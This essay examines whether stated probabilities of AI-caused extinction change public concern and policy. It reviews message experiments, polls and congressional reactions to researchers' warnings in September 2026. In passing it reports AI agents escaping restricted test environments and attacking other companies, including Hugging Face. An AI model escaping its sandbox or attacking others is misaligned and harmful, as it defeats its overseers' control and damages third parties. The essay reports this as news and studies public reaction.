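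Hubinger's warning also contains a date, "within the next decade". If people respond to it as they did to the dates in Menon and Zhang's forecasts, an earlier date would raise worry a little but barely increase support for regulation. The dates in the experiment ranged from two to 36 years away, so a narrow range doesn't explain the weak response. Disbelief may explain it, since people who think a forecast is wrong have no reason to respond to its date.

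### Ten arguments for concern and one about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on polls of the American public by AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of researchers. About 570 people took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate. Ten of the arguments gave reasons for concern, and Grace and Young (2024) set these out in full in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about AI contributing to music production.

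The average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer after reading an argument, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3%, presumably percentage points.

The music argument did about as well as the others. Two of the real arguments were worse at raising estimates, and only two were rated more compelling. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people may have rated the music argument highly because they found it a good argument about music. That would not explain why it raised estimates of extinction as much as some real arguments did.

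Small changes in a stated probability are therefore poor evidence that a message persuaded anyone. People who answer a question twice may give different numbers without changing their minds, especially on a slider, where it is hard to pick the same point again. Some may also raise their answer because they think the pollster expects it. A fair measure of an argument is how much more it moves people than an irrelevant one does. Even the direction of the overall change is uncertain. In a group of 500, the percentages above mean that 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time.

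Comparisons between individual arguments are weaker still. If AI Impacts divided people evenly, about 45 read each argument. With two groups of 45, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. That is larger than the effect of numbers on officials' support for the hostage raid. The message about scientific consensus on climate change raised worry by 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment on p(doom) would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

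In the first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. In later polls without the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. This suggests that objections can outweigh the argument they answer, although the polls took place at different times and so were not a randomised comparison. News coverage of p(doom) usually includes a critic, so its readers are in much the same position as the people in the first poll.

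### The five percent that may have lowered estimates

One of the ten arguments, an appeal to expert opinion, included a number. A commenter on AI Impacts' post noted that it described experts as giving "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a range of 0.4% to 5%. The expert-opinion argument was the worst at raising estimates of all eleven arguments, including the one about music. AI Impacts found this interesting because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction.

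The same commenter proposed that people had lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure of 5%. More than half of the participants started above 5%. Someone who starts at 24% and gives the experts' figure a quarter of the weight ends up at about 19%, while someone who starts at 1% ends up at 2%. Because high estimates can be much further from 5% than low ones, the average can drop even if many people raise their estimates.

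This is the only result here in which a stated probability of AI catastrophe might have changed people's answers, and it supports anchoring. But only about 45 people would have read the argument, and AI Impacts does not say how it decided who read which argument. Apart from its number, the argument also differed from the others by not explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe, and people may have found that unconvincing whatever the figure. AI Impacts also did not ask whether anyone was less worried afterwards.

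### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

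Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would not differ between groups. They did not vary whether a headline gave a probability.

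The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. These effects are fairly secure but small, about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the last experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance.

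Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. This is the article's best evidence for the distraction hypothesis, but in the larger third experiment the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm.

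Participants in the third experiment thought AI less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to do so within ten years. More surprisingly, they rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact if they occurred. The use of a rating scale may be part of the reason, because someone who rates job losses nine out of ten can rate human extinction only one point higher. The result also resembles the finding by Schubert and colleagues that most people do not see extinction as a different kind of disaster.

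These results contradict the idea that talk of extinction uses up a limited supply of concern about AI. They do not show whether adding a percentage would strengthen or weaken the headlines' effect. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition and AI policies, but their article reports ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, which are closer to measures of belief than of urgency.

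### Choosing the most persuasive message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling.

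In a test of six message themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want to build public demand for AI regulation. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a summary from the Centre for Future Generations, presents the work as a guide to communication strategy. They therefore have a reason to find out what works, but also a stake in the advice they offer.

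The test cannot support a conclusion that strong, because it measures preferences between messages. In each question, respondents choose one message as "most compelling" and one as "least compelling", so the votes cancel out across the 18 messages and some theme has to finish below average. That would happen whether all 18 or none of them made people more likely to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues did not compare people who had read a message with people who had not, and they did not count signatures.

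Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can also lower a theme's average considerably. Mental health would have scored neutral without a line about an AI therapist who made a user doubt "what's even real anymore". The low score for existential risk may likewise depend on how its three messages were worded. A preference for messages about jobs also doesn't prove that they lead to political action. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Menon and Zhang tested forecasts about jobs, and forecasts with earlier dates did not meaningfully raise support for government help.

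Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction warnings are weak. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The message test did not distinguish between these explanations. The third would explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, since people can already picture such weapons. Similarly, AI Impacts found that the arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people using AI to build catastrophic weapons.

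### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares presented a much longer message at the Harvard event they held in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey before and after the event.

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between seven ranges, and the two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The average, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. People who had previously heard little about the subject changed their estimates most.

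| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people who answered twice an hour apart without attending or who heard a talk on something else. The music argument shows why this matters. However, nine of the 15 newcomers changed their answer, all upward, and random variation is unlikely to explain this. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move either way, all would have moved up only once in 512 times. Social pressure is harder to rule out. Although the answers were anonymous, people who had just heard the case for alarm may have felt they should report more alarm, and newcomers had the least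 reason to resist.

The audience had also chosen to come, and Soares was studying the effect of a talk about his own book, so the result is weak evidence of how other audiences would respond. The fall among experts comes from two people, too few to show a trend.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Overall agreement started at 93% and could hardly rise, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates of the risk can endorse it.

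The CAIS statement publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, without giving a probability. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that Americans' worry about AI's effects on their daily lives was very similar in Rethink Priorities surveys before and after the statement was published. Between April and June 2023, the share who did not worry at all went from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" went from 21% to 24%. Many people surveyed in June may never have seen the statement, and those who had could fear extinction without worrying about AI day to day.

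### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In the summer of 2026 the message-testing company Engagious ran dial tests with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, comparing warnings from prominent people with an account of an actual failure (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

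Before the August groups met, details emerged of how AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

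This evidence is suggestive but weak. Engagious gives no group sizes or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, for example by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. It also does not report whether the July script included the executives' probabilities. If the finding is right, conservatives doubted the people giving the warning, so a percentage from the same people would probably not have convinced them. Unlike a p(doom), an incident gives listeners an example of AI doing what the warning describes.

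Engagious also found in July that participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a required "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. A higher estimate of extinction risk cannot win over people who already support a policy because of its effects on children or jobs, although it might make them care more about the policy.

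### Why the results differ

The studies seem to give conflicting answers about whether warnings of extinction work, but they asked different questions.

| Study | Number in the message | Outcome | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced | a date from 2026 to 2060 | worry about jobs, policy support | people who read other dates | slightly more worry with earlier dates, no meaningful change in support |
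| AI Impacts | about 5%, in one of eleven arguments | p(doom) | each person's earlier answer, and a music argument | average rise of about 1.3%, worst result for the argument with the number |
| Hoes and Gilardi | not varied | ratings of AI's risks | people who read no headlines | existential capability up 0.25–0.28 on a five-point scale, no consistent change for present harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | not varied | most and least compelling message | other messages | existential risk last of six themes |
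| Kestin and Soares | not reported | p(doom), agreement on priority | each person's earlier answer | average p(doom) up 6 points, strong agreement up 12 |
| Engagious | not reported | reactions in focus groups | an earlier script | real incident more persuasive than executives' warnings |

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines have an effect, while Trippenbach and colleagues found extinction to be the weakest theme. Both findings would be true if extinction messages raised concern a little and messages about jobs raised it more. Hoes and Gilardi would detect the small rise because they compared reading the headlines with reading nothing, and Trippenbach and colleagues would still rank extinction last. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which fits that ranking.

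The Harvard audience changed their views much more than AI Impacts' participants, but they spent an hour on the subject and had come because it interested them. Soares could also answer the counterarguments that Kestin raised, whereas the 40 people in AI Impacts' first poll read counterarguments with no reply, and their estimates tended to fall. One commenter on AI Impacts' post suggested printing a reply beneath each counterargument to see whether estimates would stop falling, but nobody has reported trying this.

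A message can also change people's beliefs without changing their priorities or the policies they support. Menon and Zhang found a small effect on worry and no meaningful effect on policy support in the same people. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

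## Polls and the warnings of September 2026

Jain's figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American online magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Hubinger gave his ten percent estimate three months later. If people can expect extinction and still care more about other issues, then a number might have little political effect even if it raised their estimates of the risk.

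The gap is wider than the two percentages suggest. Jain also reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of all voters who thought it likely and did put AI in their top two, or 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73% of voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, nearly nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely named two other issues as more important than AI.

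### Belief without priority

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Polls on other effects of AI fit this view. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey from March, found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it would make their own obsolete. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports the same pattern in an April Fox News poll. Voters who thought AI hurts job creation in the United States outnumbered those who thought it helps by 35 points. The difference was 5 points on people's daily lives.

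Opinion on AI has moved fastest on data centres, which people can see. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers interviewed about 1,300 American adults in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. None of these questions concerned extinction. Extinction would affect everyone, so if distance explains its low priority, it must be distance in time or the difficulty of picturing the event.

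Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022, because voters reacted only after it happened. Voters could not react after extinction, so a smaller AI disaster would have to provoke them first. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make voters care.

Another explanation is that people feel unable to do anything about AI. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. It quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who brought up the film *Terminator* when asked about AI and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Few people in the poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so even a voter who cared only about AI would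 not know whom to vote for. But naming AI as a top issue in a survey takes no effort or commitment, so helplessness could explain the 6% only if it stopped people caring as well as acting.

Some people do report acting when the action is easy. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults told the polling firm Opinium in September that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. The vast majority of them had only cut down. This is the only evidence on action from that month, and it's weak because people are poor judges of why they changed a habit and Opinium did not measure anyone's AI use.

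A third possibility is that many people who call extinction "likely" don't mean it. In an older YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion and 62% of an act of God. Some respondents evidently use "likely" for anything they cannot rule out. Among people whom Annenberg interviewed twice, however, opinions about AI in general were about as stable as reports of their own behaviour. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for AI's impact on the country and 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month. Answers about extinction are probably less stable, because they depend so much on the scale that pollsters offer.

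The question's format also makes some of the gap inevitable, because voters can choose only two issues and may pick inflation and healthcare. Concern about AI is high when respondents don't have to choose between issues. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Competition between issues can explain why few voters rank AI highly, but not why voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than everyone else to do so. A person who was convinced that AI would kill her family would not put the price of petrol first. These voters must therefore have seen the danger as distant or not firmly believed in it, and the polls support both explanations.

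### The posts of 8 and 9 September

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he resigned on 8 September, four months after joining Anthropic, and gave up his shares. On X he wrote, without giving a percentage, that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

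Hubinger called Coxon "correct" the next day and added his estimate of more than 10%. Other researchers gave warnings without an estimate. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that this "could happen in the next few years". Common Dreams quoted Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, as writing that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

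Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views by the time Axios reported on the panic later that week, so the most viewed message had no number in it. But one person can view a post several times, and the total includes people who looked up Coxon's post after reading Hubinger's. Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. He added his position as head of alignment science, the phrase "kill all humans" and the percentage all at once, so any of them could have been responsible.

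The percentage gave journalists a specific figure from a named insider to report. CBS News built its headline on it, although the article noted that the idea of AI threatening humanity was not new and that executives at both companies had raised it before. Later in September, LBC still used Hubinger's 10% as its main example of the warnings. But Solender's article about Congress, which quoted Hubinger on AI killing all humans, left out the 10% and still ran under a headline about panic.

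### Polls taken after the posts

The polling firm Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said advanced AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Given a choice, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue.

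The 17% gave a far more pessimistic answer than Hubinger's, but they may not disagree with him. His estimate covers a decade, while Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, refers to AI destroying humanity "one day". Respondents also answered in words, not percentages. Someone who had adopted Hubinger's 10% could have called it either a moderate or a significant risk, so the poll cannot show whether his number anchored anyone's estimate.

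About half of respondents thought AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. By then Amodei, Altman and Musk had also called for slower development, so people were responding to much more than two posts by researchers.

Public First asked the same questions in five other countries on the same dates. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that between 45% and 51% of people supported a pause across Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States, and between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk. The American figures were not unusual. They were near the top of the range for perceived risk and in the middle for support for a pause. The other countries are not a control group, however, because Coxon and Hubinger also made news outside the United States.

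Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was published on 30 September and has the same main title as its March release. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, for a headline total of 73%. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%), although Coxon had warned about systems that escape control.

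Support for stopping AI depended on which other options a poll offered. Politico described only one alternative to a pause, continuing development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans favoured slowing development but not stopping it. Public opinion may have been the same in all three polls, but a campaigner could cite Politico's as evidence of demand for a moratorium, and an AI company could cite the other two to argue against one.

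### Comparing answers before and after

It is tempting to line up polls on extinction by date and read off a trend.

| Poll | Date | What respondents were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2023) | April 2023 | concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% concerned |
| YouGov (2023) | November 2023 | the same | 43% concerned |
| YouGov | earlier in 2026 | concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% concerned |
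| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026 | whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 2026 | risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

The questions in the last rows of the table are easier to agree with, which may explain the apparent jump in concern after the posts. Someone can be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival while doubting that any technology "will cause" the end of the human race. A respondent who, like Hubinger, put the chance of extinction at 10% would honestly call it unlikely in The Argument's poll, a moderate risk in Politico's and very concerning in Quinnipiac's. The table is consistent with either a large rise in fear after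 9 September or no rise at all.

In March, Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, including 38% who were "very" concerned. In September, it found that 73% were concerned about human survival, again including 38% who were "very" concerned. These figures don't show whether concern changed, because the March question covered everything about AI, including jobs and privacy.

Quinnipiac asked one question unchanged in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026, which was whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who expected more harm was 44%, then 55%, then 53%. The September poll covered 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to a summary in Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The March poll's margin was 3.3 points. Given both margins,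 the change since March was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

The big increase therefore came before the public had heard of Coxon. Gallup (2026), published before the posts, also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years. This doesn't show that the warnings had no effect, because Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life. Rethink Priorities' surveys around the CAIS statement have the same limitation.

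YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* comes closest to a repeated question about extinction. The share who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov may have done the interviews before Coxon resigned, so the 19-point rise among liberals cannot be credited to him or to Hubinger. The circulation of p(doom) figures does not explain the rise by itself either, because conservatives had access to the same expert estimates during those three years and their concern barely changed.

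Americans were still divided by party after the posts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious on 18–21 September. Politico's poll showed a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

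None of this shows whether AI rose from its low place among voters' priorities. In October, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't measure how much AI matters to them compared with the cost of living. Repeating The Argument's top-two question would be a better test. If the share naming AI had risen from 6% to, for example, 15%, that would suggest the September alarm had changed priorities as well as opinions.

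### The response in Washington

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days of the posts, according to Solender. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and as including lawmakers who seldom push hard on AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who leads the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, spoke on television about legislation on "catastrophic risks".

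Most of the legislation under discussion was older than the posts.

| Proposal | When it began | Position in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran: a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems | apparently the bill that CBS News dates to July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | in the House |
| Six House members: independent security audits of the most powerful models | July | in the House |
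| John Thune and Amy Klobuchar: rules for AI products, including tests with government experts | Thune described it to Reuters in July | still in draft |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar: a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | the week before Coxon resigned | announced, not yet introduced |

The public had also backed the Sanders and Casar plan before the posts could have had much effect. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it and published the results on 9 September, the day Hubinger posted. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Data for Progress described a specific bill, while Politico's poll a week later asked people to choose between two directions, so the 48% result for a pause in that poll does not show that support fell.

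On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first state law on how independent auditors should evaluate AI products. The state legislature had already passed it, so the posts could at most have affected when he signed it.

Solender described members of Congress as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create one if his party won the majority. Republican leaders gave no sign of hurry. The House had four more working days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. Bills lapse if this Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027, and many Democrats were already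 talking about AI as work for the next Congress.

President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), he rejected a ban on superintelligence because he wanted America to lead the race. On 19 September he announced plans for an AI force. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. His own voters gave him less reason to change course, since 44% of them favoured a pause and 40% favoured continuing in Politico's poll. Nearly half of them said the United States should keep its lead in AI even if that meant taking risks.

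The lawmakers quoted by Solender, Reuters and Common Dreams did not repeat Hubinger's 10%. Sanders spoke of "a very real possibility" that AI could escape human control, which is a verbal probability with positive directionality. Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, said that Washington needed to wake up. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, was the only politician quoted who used a percentage. He said that "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon attack, an AI-backed dictatorship or an economy wrecked by a rogue AI was too great. Like Cheney, he treated the probability as a threshold, so his argument works equally well at 10% or 3%. Politicians who reason this way need only believe that the risk is not negligible.

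The top Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. This doesn't show that a p(doom) makes the danger easier to dismiss, because Coxon had given no number. The lawmaker objected to the prediction of mass death by the end of the decade. A percentage might even have made it sound less extreme, since "more than 10%" allows for an almost 90% chance of survival. The same lawmaker also supported a select committee on AI, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

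### How much the number can explain

After Hubinger posted a percentage chance of human extinction, Axios reported that alarm grew, and more lawmakers spoke up in the following days than after any earlier warning from the companies' staff. The episode counts against the strong claim that a number always makes a warning feel less urgent by leading people to treat extinction as a dry calculation.

It is still possible that the alarm would have been even greater if Hubinger had stopped after his first sentence, though nobody can test this weaker version of the claim. Solender's article shows that the first sentence could frighten people without the second.

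The episode also does not show that the number caused the alarm, because other things could have caused it. Coxon's resignation cost him money, which made him more believable than an executive who warns of disaster and keeps selling the product. Both men worked, or had just worked, at one of the companies they were describing. "Kill all humans" is far blunter than the usual language about catastrophic risk. The public had also been hearing for two months about AI agents that broke out of tests and attacked other companies, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic and Meta. Participants in Engagious focus groups that summer had already found such an incident more persuasive than executives' warnings.

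An earlier warning from employees of the same companies offers a rough comparison. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, CBS News reports. Far more people signed the letter than wrote the September posts, but Congress reacted less to it. The passage CBS quotes gives no probability, but it also doesn't mention deaths, and the signatories were not resigning.

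Marks's post is a closer match for Hubinger's. Marks worked at the same company, responded to the same resignation in the same week, and also warned of human extinction, but gave no percentage. CBS put Hubinger's words in its headline and Reuters included them in its report, but neither article included Marks's. This is consistent with a percentage helping a warning get into the news, which could raise public concern by reaching more people, even if the percentage didn't make each reader more worried. But Hubinger was also more senior and his sentence was more quotable, so editors might have chosen him even without the percentage.
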